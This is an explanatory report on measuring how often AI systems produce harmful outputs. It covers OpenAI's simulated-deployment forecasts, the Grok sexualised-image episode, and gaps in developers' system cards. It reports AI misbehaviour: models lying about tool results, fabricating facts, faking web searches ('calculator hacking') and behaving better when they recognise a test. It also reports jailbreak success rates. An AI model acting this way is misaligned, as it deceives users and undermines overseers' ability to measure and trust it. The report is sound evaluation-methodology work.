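Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, and when violations are rare, the model's false positives inflate the measured prevalence. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but its rule of thumb is to correct it once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

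Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports, so counting complaints is easier than measuring prevalence but a poor substitute for it. Some people don't report violating content because they were looking for it. This is probably an even bigger problem for chatbots, because the person who receives a sexual deepfake is usually the one who asked for it.

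A chatbot developer can sample its own logs in much the same way, but it generally can't weight by views because it doesn't know how many people see an image after the user saves it. The logs also contain nothing about a new model until people start using it.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to forecast failure rates before release. The method has five steps:

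1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Grade each reply with a language model that has fixed instructions for every category. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
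5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way, and compare the rates.

Because the prompts come from ordinary use, they contain each kind of request in roughly realistic proportions. They also don't look like a test, so the model is less likely to identify them as one and behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

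The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast rates for 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content and conversations with vulnerable users, and nine covered misbehaviour such as lying about the results of a web search. They registered these forecasts publicly on 6 March. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team first looked at the real rates. The forecasts for two earlier models were retrospective.

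These are six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

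### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

The simulation was best at predicting whether a large change would be up or down. The researchers compared it with the difficult prompts over three releases, on the nine categories both covered. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). The simulation's one mistake was to predict that sexual content would become less common with GPT-5.2, when the rate actually rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

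Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the two methods gave different results in only five of them. The simulation was right in all five, but five fair coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time. Three of the five cases were about extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures with any of the models and so couldn't show a change in either direction. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

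The forecast for GPT-5.4 was furthest off on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate would have been a closer estimate, off by a factor of about three.

The researchers' main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would do better than a forecast of no change. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of failures that later occurred. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast, so the hypothesis failed. Calculator hacking accounted for much of the shortfall, although the simulation's average would have been very slightly worse even without it.

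Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. Developers most need to know about large changes. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because their rates changed.

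A second preregistered test compared the simulation with rates the researchers had estimated from the difficult prompts. The simulation did better in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the results.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since this kept users' requests the same, any remaining gap between simulated and real rates came from the simulation itself, for example from differences in how web searches worked. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. One likely cause, which OpenAI has since fixed, was that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live product.

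Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release can't reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader produces both numbers. For sexual content involving minors, the measured rate was 12.3 per 100,000. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about ten of those 12.3 would be false alarms, and the forecast could still look accurate.

OpenAI now publishes these forecasts in system cards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It also reported that its simulation of GPT-5.5 had a median error of a factor of 1.2, but it got this figure by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations, which is easier than forecasting a new model. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

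### What the simulation leaves out

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Rarer failures require the forecasting methods described earlier or targeted attacks.

The simulation also replaces only one reply. If the new model refuses, the person may reword the request, but the old conversation doesn't contain that reworded message. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. But those forecasts were for average traffic, and persistent attackers are probably a tiny share of it.

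Some traffic never enters the sample. The study excluded:

- conversations with file attachments
- ChatGPT's temporary chats
- business accounts, developers' use through the API and the coding tool Codex
- users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

These exclusions matter a great deal for sexual deepfakes, because the sample leaves out any conversation with an uploaded photo. People who make deepfakes may also use a temporary chat or an app that reaches the model through the API. The 0.110% rate for sexual content therefore can't be used to estimate how often people succeed in making deepfakes from photos. The GPT-5.6 forecasts have the same gap, because OpenAI included only text-only conversations. The study also covered only language models, not OpenAI's image generator.

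OpenAI could in principle replay photo edits with a new image generator, but each failure would create another sexual image of a real person, possibly an illegal one. It would be safer to sample images that the current product has already made, with extra samples from edits of photos of people. However, reviewers would have to look at users' private images, and the result would apply to the current generator, not the new one.

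The method may be easier to extend to software tools. In a test on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI had a second language model imitate the responses of files, programs and online services. When that model had enough background information, another model could barely tell the simulated sessions from real ones. In OpenAI's later simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

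### What outside testers can use instead

Outside testers without access to ChatGPT's logs can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats without identifying details.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat estimates are useful for spotting a common problem but are a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

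Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same approach on five OpenAI models. 95% of their estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The largest errors were in six categories connected with tools and long tasks, such as claiming to work in the background. WildChat has few conversations of that kind. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

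People who know that strangers will read their chats are also unlikely to ask for a sexual image of someone they know. Sheahan and Carroll worry more generally that volunteers' conversations might underrepresent sensitive uses. For deepfakes, this could be a much bigger problem than the age of the data.

WildChat lets outsiders test different companies' models on the same realistic prompts. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies and ranked them by how often an OpenAI model judged their replies to be misaligned. But only OpenAI's models had real rates to compare with the estimates, so the errors in the other companies' estimated rates are unknown.

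Researchers can study more of the content on social media, because much of it is public. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports prevalence estimates that broadly match those from its first measurement. Outsiders could likewise estimate how many sexualised images Grok posted publicly on X. Most chatbot conversations are more like private messages, which Meta excludes from its prevalence figures.

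A company can also let an outsider inspect its methods. Google hired Arnold Barnett to review how YouTube measures its violative view rate. He read internal documents, interviewed the company's data scientists and analysed summary data, and in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021) he called the approach "thoroughly sensible". Such a review can find a flaw in the sampling, but it isn't an independent measurement.

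For now, usually only a chatbot's developer, such as OpenAI, can measure how often the chatbot fails in real use or how many of its users show signs of a mental health crisis. When people download an image generator and run it on their own computers, even the developer has no logs to sample.

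## From a small rate to a large number of harmful outputs

To turn a failure rate into a number of harmful outputs, someone has to multiply it by the traffic it applies to. Over any period,

expected harmful outputs = (requests × share seeking the harm × failure rate on those requests) + (innocent requests × failure rate on innocent requests)

Suppose an image generator gets 100 million requests a day, 0.1% of them are for sexual deepfakes, and 1% of those succeed. Then the generator gets 100,000 requests for sexual deepfakes a day and produces 1,000.

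The 1% failure rate applies only to the 100,000 daily requests that resemble the test prompts, which gives about 1,000 deepfakes a day. Multiplying 1% by all 100 million requests would give a million, which is 1,000 times too many, because it counts ordinary requests, such as those for birthday cards, as attempts to make deepfakes. A prevalence is already a share of all traffic, so multiplying it by all traffic is correct. For example, GPT-5.4 Thinking's rate of 0.110% for sexual content in ChatGPT means about 1,100 rule-breaking replies per million.

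The second half of the formula, which covers innocent requests, is easy to forget. If one innocent request in a million accidentally produces a harmful image, the other 99.9 million requests add about 100 harmful images a day. If one in 100,000 does, they add 999, which about doubles the total from deliberate requests alone, even though innocent requests then fail only a thousandth as often as deliberate ones. A red-team test made up entirely of attacks can't show which of these two rates is closer to the truth.

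The share of requests that seek the harm is usually the least certain number. If that share is between 0.03% and 0.3%, and the failure rate is between 0.3% and 3%, the deliberate requests could produce between 90 and 9,000 deepfakes a day.

The effect of lowering the failure rate also depends on whether users retry. The 100,000 requests could come from 100,000 people who each try once, or from 1,000 people who each keep trying until they succeed, which takes 100 attempts on average. Either group gets 1,000 deepfakes in total. If the developer halves the failure rate, the people who try once get 500, but the people who keep trying still get 1,000 by sending twice as many requests. Most real users probably fall somewhere in between, so halving the failure rate should prevent some deepfakes but perhaps not half of them.

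Failures can also attract users. If people see that a generator will undress someone in a photo, more of them will ask it to, and the share of requests for such images will rise. A forecast that assumes a fixed share will then be too low.

### The expected number and the chance of at least one

The expected number is an average, and it can be less than one. If failures are independent and the expected number is λ (lambda), then

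chance of at least one harmful output ≈ 1 − e^(−λ)

| Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% |

For sexual deepfakes, the expected number matters more than the chance of at least one. Cutting the expected number from 1,000 a day to 500 could spare hundreds of people, even though the chance of at least one would remain practically 100%.

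The chance of at least one harmful output matters more when a single one could be a disaster, such as working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. If a chatbot got as many requests as the hypothetical generator, 36.5 billion a year, and one in a million was for such instructions, there would be 36,500 attempts a year. To keep the chance of even one success at 1%, the chatbot's failure rate on those attempts would have to be about one in 3.7 million. The chance of an actual attack would be lower, because someone would still have to carry out the instructions.

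Sexual images of children belong in both groups. Making even one is a crime in many countries, so a developer should care about the first image, but 23,000 are still far worse than 23.

Averages can also hide bursts. A generator that averages 1,000 deepfakes a day might make about 1,000 every day, or it might make none for 99 days and 100,000 on the hundredth, when a prompt that produces them spreads on social media. The chance of at least one deepfake on a randomly chosen day is practically 100% in the first case and 1% in the second. Moderators who had planned for 1,000 a day would be overwhelmed on the hundredth day.

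### How many sexualised images Grok made

Grok produced a burst of this kind at the end of 2025. Users on X could tag the chatbot's account under someone's photo and ask for an altered version, which it then posted publicly. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), requests to undress people had been increasing for months, and straightforward prompts worked without a jailbreak.

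Use of Grok's image feature jumped on 29 December, shortly after Elon Musk announced one-click editing of images on X. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. X then restricted the feature to paying users, and in mid-January it announced a block on pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

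The best-known estimate of the harm comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool labelled 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, meaning realistic pictures of a person in a sexual pose or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. Of these, 101 (0.5% of the sample) appeared to show children. Scaled up to the full set, these rates give about 3.0 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

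The calculation needs no assumption about how many people were seeking the harm, because the CCDH sampled what Grok posted.

The estimate for images of children has more sampling error relative to its size. The Wilson interval for 101 in 20,000 is 0.42% to 0.61%, or about 19,000 to 28,000 images. For all sexualised images, the sampling error is only about 30,000 either way, or 1%.

Neither interval allows for labelling mistakes. The CCDH reports an F1 score of 95% for its tool, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that really are sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool flags. If all the mistakes were false alarms, the true total would be about 2.7 million. If they were all misses, it would be about 3.3 million. Labelling could therefore add ten times as much uncertainty as sampling.

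For children, people checked the images by hand to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. This check was essential because a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of the sample would have added about 200 false cases to the 101. But it couldn't recover images the tool had missed, and "clearly under 18" probably excludes many older teenagers. The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, which might have kept some of the worst images out of the count. These problems suggest that 23,000 is too low, though reviewers may also have mistaken some young-looking adults for children.

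### Three estimates compared

The New York Times made its own estimate. AI Forensics had already published an analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January.

| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in a sexual pose or revealing clothing, or sexual fluids | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
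| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million | None |

Much of the gap between 1.8 million and 3.0 million comes from what each group counted. The New York Times counted only women. In Bouchaud's data, 81% of the images with people in minimal attire showed women. Those images of women made up 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41%. Applying the same 81% to the CCDH's figure gives about 53%, so some of the gap remains. The newspaper called its estimate conservative, and the CCDH's definition may also have been broader.

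Bouchaud didn't scale up the results and warned against applying them beyond the images collected. This was sensible, because the collection wasn't exhaustive and mostly came from before the peak. Scaling up the wrong figure could also have led to a large overestimate of the number of images showing children in minimal attire. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but most of those people were not in minimal attire. Bouchaud manually identified 30 images of girls or young women who were, or 0.15% of the total.

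That is less than a third of the CCDH's 0.5%, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The CCDH counted sexual poses as well as revealing clothing, and it covered the days when Grok was used most. Gemini may also have missed some children. The 23,000 estimate therefore depends more on definitions, dates and age judgements than its interval of 19,000 to 28,000 suggests.

None of the three studies measured consent. The CCDH didn't collect the prompts or the original photos, so it couldn't tell whether the people shown had agreed, whether there was an original photo, or whether that photo was already sexualised. Some later accounts omit this caveat. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), calls all three million images non-consensual, and heise online's *Analyses* calls them deepfakes.

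Many of the images were probably non-consensual. In Bouchaud's sample of posts that mentioned Grok, 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. But these figures include people who were asking Grok a question, and they don't measure how many of the resulting images were sexualised. A defensible summary is that Grok posted about three million sexualised images, and an unknown but probably large share showed real people who hadn't consented.

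### A high rate and a low one

Nearly two-thirds of the images Grok posted were sexualised, so the total of three million is not an example of a small failure rate producing a large number. Anyone who checked ten of the images would have noticed the problem.

Over 11 days, 0.5% of Grok's images were sexualised images of children, an average of one every 41 seconds. A reviewer who looked at 200 of Grok's images picked at random would have had a 36% chance of finding no such image.

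The prevalence of 0.5% is the share of images that resulted from requests of this kind. It would be low if Grok's safeguards stopped most of these requests, but also if Grok always complied and few people asked. Bouchaud lists several requests to sexualise or degrade teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves, and Grok complied with all of them. Because Bouchaud studied images Grok had already made, these examples can't show how often it refused.

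### A million people in crisis

A low rate can also be a share of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this came to about 1.2 million people, as The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reported. An estimated 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

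These are counts of users in need. They don't show how often ChatGPT responded badly or whether it contributed to the users' distress. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are thinking about suicide.

Estimating the number of bad responses also requires the failure rate in these users' conversations. OpenAI reported that its new model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The 9% failure rate on the test therefore can't be applied to 1.2 million people to conclude that 108,000 of them get a bad response each week.

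OpenAI also estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% less common. Without a starting rate, we can't calculate the number of these responses either. Falls from 10% to 3.5% and from 0.1% to 0.035% are both 65% reductions, but the first would leave 100 times as many bad responses.

The 1.2 million figure is uncertain. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives for its detection system to find a useful share of the real cases. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The system will also have missed people whose messages gave no explicit sign.

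The number also grows as the product gains users. By October 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. If the share were still 0.15%, that would be 1.35 million people a week, or 150,000 more than a year earlier. Multiplying the weekly number by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total, because many people probably appear in more than one week.

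Even a rough count can help a developer decide what to work on. An improvement that affected only one in 100 of these users would reach about 12,000 people a week.

### What a count leaves out

A total gives every output the same weight, so a picture of someone in an ordinary swimsuit adds as much to the CCDH's three million as one of someone in a sexual pose. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reported that Musk denied knowing of any "naked underage images". His denial doesn't necessarily contradict the estimate of 23,000 images of children, since many of those could show children in bikinis.

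The CCDH's count probably missed images that were more severe, because it covered only what Grok posted on X and not what users generated privately. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes topless pictures of girls on a dark web forum, which users there said they had made with Grok.

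The number of images can differ from the number of victims. Bouchaud describes several commenters altering pictures from a single post in different ways, which produced many images of the same victim. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that one image in the CCDH's sample showed six young girls. The 23,000 images could therefore show more or fewer than 23,000 children. The number of people who made them is also unknown, although the 20,000 images of all kinds in Bouchaud's collection came from about 8,500 users.

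Comparing totals can be misleading for the same reasons. Conger and colleagues contrast the 1.8 million images Grok made in nine days with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok's total is about 40 times as large. But it isn't clear that Grok did 40 times as much harm, because the forum's collection consisted of sexual deepfake videos, while many of Grok's images were only suggestive.

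A count of images also doesn't measure how many people saw them or how long they stayed online. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, a week or more after Grok had posted them. If that share holds for the full set, about 6,800 were still accessible. According to Engadget, some images remained available through a direct link even after X removed the posts. None of the three studies estimated the number of views.

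Finally, some users would have made the same image with another tool. Blocking those users would have lowered Grok's count without helping the victim. Measuring how much harm Grok added would require subtracting the images that people would have made anyway.

Some evidence suggests that this number is small. After X announced its restrictions, Reuters sent Grok 43 requests for altered pictures and got sexualised images in 29 cases. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all declined identical or nearly identical requests from Reuters. A user who tried another mainstream chatbot would therefore probably have failed, at least with the same wording.

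People determined to get sexual images of someone could also use nudifying apps or run models at home. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a 4chan board where people ask others to make such images. These options all existed in late December, when Grok was posting about 35,000 images of any kind a day. In early January it was posting nearly 500,000. Most of the extra users were probably joining a one-click trend they could see all over X, and few would have gone looking for a specialist forum.

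### Reporting rates and reporting counts

A rate is much better than a count for comparing products, or one product before and after a change to its filters. An app made for undressing photos might produce 10,000 deepfakes a month and refuse nobody. A general image generator with 100 million monthly requests might produce the same number, because a few of the people who want deepfakes get past its filters. Only the rates show that the first product has no safeguards and the second has fairly good ones. Counts also rise and fall with popularity, so a company could report fewer harmful outputs only because it had lost customers.

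The argument for reporting counts is that rates can improve while more people get hurt. If a developer halves its failure rate while the number of people seeking deepfakes triples, there will be 50% more deepfakes. Prevalence can improve even when the model is no safer. If innocent requests double and nothing else changes, the share of harmful images falls by about half, but there are just as many victims. Police forces and helplines also can't plan from a percentage, because they need to know how many cases to expect.

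Courts may need counts as well. In November 2026, Virginia sued SpaceX over Grok and cited the CCDH's estimates of three million and 23,000 images. According to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026), the state wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection laws. The total would depend on the number of violations, which isn't necessarily the number of images, so a rate of only 0.5% would be a weak defence against an accusation of 23,000 violations.

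But some counts depend partly on how hard a company looks for harm. The same complaint states that xAI, which developed Grok, sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports between September and December 2025. A company that looked less would have filed fewer reports, and its product would have seemed safer. The complaint also alleges that police could not at first use more than 90% of the reports because basic information was missing.

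People usually reply that a reader needs both the rate and the count, and the Grok case supports this. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The total number of images also dropped once X restricted the feature to paying users, so the count of sexualised images must have fallen by more than the percentage suggests. Anyone following either figure would have concluded that the problem was largely under control.

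Yet in Reuters' later test, 67% of the requests produced a sexualised image. With only 43 requests, the Wilson interval is 53% to 80%, but even the lower end is a very high failure rate. The restrictions differed between X and Grok's own app, which could explain some of the contrast between this rate and the low count. Fewer people may also have been asking for such images, in which case the count could have risen again with the next trend.

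A company that already samples its traffic can publish both the prevalence and the count of harmful outputs with little extra work, because the count is the prevalence multiplied by the total number of outputs. Outsiders could do this calculation for Grok because its images were public posts on X. They can't do it for ChatGPT Images 2.0, because its 0.87% failure rate applies only to test prompts.

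## What developers report and what a full report would contain

Developers choose what to put in a system card, so even two cards from the same company can leave out different things. The table compares OpenAI's cards for its video generator and two versions of its image generator with xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which covers a text model.

| | Sora 2 (September 2025) | Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) |
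|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rate | Unsafe videos that the filters blocked | Unsafe images that reached the user, and what each filter caught | Unsafe images that reached the user | Harmful requests that the model went along with |
| Number of trials | "Thousands" of prompts | Exact | Not given | Not given |
| Number of failures | Not given | Exact | Not given | Not given |
| Attempts per prompt | Not given | One in standard mode, more in thinking mode | Not given | Not given |
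| Intervals or significance tests | None | None | Significance tests | None |
| Grader's error rate | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Categories | Six | All combined | Nine | Separate tests, including self-harm and child safety |
| Harmless requests blocked | By category | Not given | Not given | Cybersecurity only |

Only the Images 2.0 card lets a reader calculate a confidence interval without guessing the size of the test.

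### How OpenAI's cards changed

Of these four cards, only Sora 2's has a rate for sexual content that uses a person's likeness. OpenAI found that its filters blocked 98.40% of unsafe sexual videos with a likeness and 96.04% of those without one, so they missed 1.60% and 3.96%. The filters may have been stricter about real people, but readers can't check whether the gap is more than chance without knowing how many unsafe videos were in each group. The difference would be statistically significant with 500 videos per group, but not with 200.

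Even a precise miss rate wouldn't show how often people could make sexual deepfakes with Sora, because the unsafe videos came from the helpful-only model, not the released one. At launch, OpenAI also blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in, and restricted uploads of realistic photos of people. Outside red teamers tried forbidden uploads and jailbreaks. OpenAI used their findings to adjust its filters, but doesn't report how often the red teamers succeeded.

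In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI gives the numerator and denominator for every rate, so readers can recalculate them. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI gives percentages instead of counts. It defines "Total Prompts" but doesn't give the total. It also leaves out each filter's catch rate and the number of times the grader judged each image.

OpenAI also later gave less detail about a separate test of its filter for images that could help someone make a biological weapon. In April, it said it had tested the filter on 772 images. In September, it referred only to "an evaluation set of images". Both times it wrote that the filter performed comparably to its text filters, but it gave no rate for either.

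OpenAI also made important improvements in the September card by breaking the results down by category, running the older model on the same prompts, testing the differences for significance and adding a paragraph on limitations. The September card gives a rate for sexual images, which the April card doesn't cover specifically, but readers have to infer that the rate probably comes from 193 prompts. OpenAI could have kept the advantages of both formats by adding a column of counts to the September table.

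### Cards from xAI, Anthropic and Google

The Grok 4.6 card gives many rates but no sample sizes, though a reader can sometimes work out a minimum. xAI reports that the model complied with 0.04% of standard jailbreaks, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5. If xAI scored each attempt as a pass or a failure, it must have run at least about 2,200 attempts, because a single failure in a smaller test would round to 0.05% or more.

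Readers can't infer the number of prompts from the 0.00% on the child safety test. If xAI used 100 independent prompts, the true rate could be as high as 3%. With 10,000, the limit would be 0.03%.

On StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Kaur lists 313 prompts in this set, but no whole number out of 313 rounds to either percentage. xAI may have repeated the prompts, used only some of them or averaged partial scores. The rise would be statistically significant if each model's rate came from 1,000 independent prompts, but not if it came from 313.

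The names of the rates can also mislead. xAI reports 0.84% "compliance" on its self-harm test, but it also counts a refusal as a failure if the model doesn't direct the user to help, so some of that 0.84% could be refusals. For jailbreaks, the denominator may have changed between cards. The test in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) measured whether an attack made the model answer requests it would previously have refused. In the Grok 4.6 card, the rate is the share of all attacks that the model should refuse but doesn't. Harmful requests that a model answers even without a jailbreak count as failures under the later definition but seem to be excluded from the earlier one.

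It isn't entirely clear which product the Grok 4.6 figures describe. xAI tested jailbreaks against its production safeguards, but it adds extra filters only on some of the services that offer the model. A customer who uses Grok through a service without those filters may have less protection than the card suggests.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 covers single requests, longer conversations, and the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. The card also shows why developers should report a failure rate together with the policy behind it. Anthropic lets Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which it had blocked for Claude Fable 5. If a test counted such answers as failures for Fable 5, no longer counting them would lower Opus 5's failure rate without changing what the model wrote.

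Google's cards for image and video generators contain much less. *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (Google DeepMind, 2026) compares the generator with eight others on quality and gives a margin of error for every score, such as 1,059 ± 7 for general text-to-image quality with thinking turned on. For safety, the card lists the kinds of testing Google did and the content it prohibits, and refers readers to the card for the underlying text model, but it gives no failure rate. Google evidently knows how to report uncertainty, so it chose not to publish safety figures.

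The May 2026 version of *Gemini Omni Flash*, Google DeepMind's card for a video generator, similarly describes human and automated red teaming but gives no results. Fortune reported earlier that an AI governance expert called the safety information in the six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a text model, "meager", and that Google promised a more detailed report later.

Google does disclose sample sizes for one of its safety filters, in the *ShieldGemma model card*. It tested an image filter on about 500 examples for each type of harm, and 39% of the examples for sexual content were harmful. Any miss rate for sexual images is therefore based on about 195 harmful images. If the filter missed ten of them, the Wilson interval would be 2.8% to 9.2%.

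Cards can also change after publication. xAI revised the Grok 4.6 card after five days and corrected the results of four tests, including the one on self-harm. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's cards, lists an August update to the Omni Flash card. Anyone who quotes a rate should give the date of the version they used.

### Kaur's review and template

Kaur made a preliminary review of nine safety documents from leading developers. Only one result gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a harm rate. None of the documents described the correlation between trials.

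The exception was probably Anthropic's report of four failures in 328 prompts for Claude 2, from which Kaur could calculate an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The Images 2.0 card gives several exact counts, so it presumably wasn't one of the nine documents.

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, to be filled in for each type of harm and each model. Much of it is information that developers already have when they finish a test:

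- the type of harm, the method of attack and what counts as one trial
- the number of trials, failures and outputs per prompt
- the correlation between related trials, with one interval that ignores it and another that allows for it
- the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, and its chance of detecting it.

One field is for the strongest claim the test supports. A developer whose product passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench can claim strong evidence against a 1% failure rate, but for a harm that might occur 0.01% of the time, it can claim only the upper limit of one in 174. Kaur thinks the developer should publish that limit instead of writing that it observed no harmful outputs.

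Several fields in the template need new measurements, though Kaur argues that developers already hold all the data they need. Developers do have the counts, and they can compute the intervals with a few lines of code. But testers have to run an attack on an unsafe model to find out how often it works there, and they have to write and test rephrased requests to find out whether the safeguards still hold. They also need attacks that the developer didn't use when building the safeguards.

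Another field records how closely the test prompts resemble real requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other but only about 0.06 against the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, as one would expect of lists of harmful requests. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. For now, only developers have the logs needed to fill in this field properly.

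The template also has no field for the grader, so a developer could complete all 22 fields and readers still could not tell whether a 1% failure rate was mostly grading errors. Other missing fields are the filter settings, the product version and the share of harmless requests that the product refuses.

Chouldechova and colleagues start from the definitions instead. They call for a probabilistic threat model, which describes what the testers want to measure before they measure it. It covers:

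- the success criteria, such as what makes an edited photo a sexual deepfake
- the range of goals, such as which people and what kinds of picture the attackers want
- the conditions, such as the number of attempts and whether the testers developed the attack on this product or a different one.

The testers must also state how they combine the attempts into a rate. Writing all this down takes very little time, but deciding what to write may be difficult. For example, a company that has never decided whether a bikini picture counts as a failure will have to do so.

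### Standards for tests and reports

Some organisations have tried to make evaluation more uniform. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, launched AILuminate in December 2024. It tests text chatbots on 12 types of hazard with 12,000 hidden prompts and gives each system one of five grades. For the top grade, "Excellent", fewer than 0.1% of responses may break the benchmark's rules.

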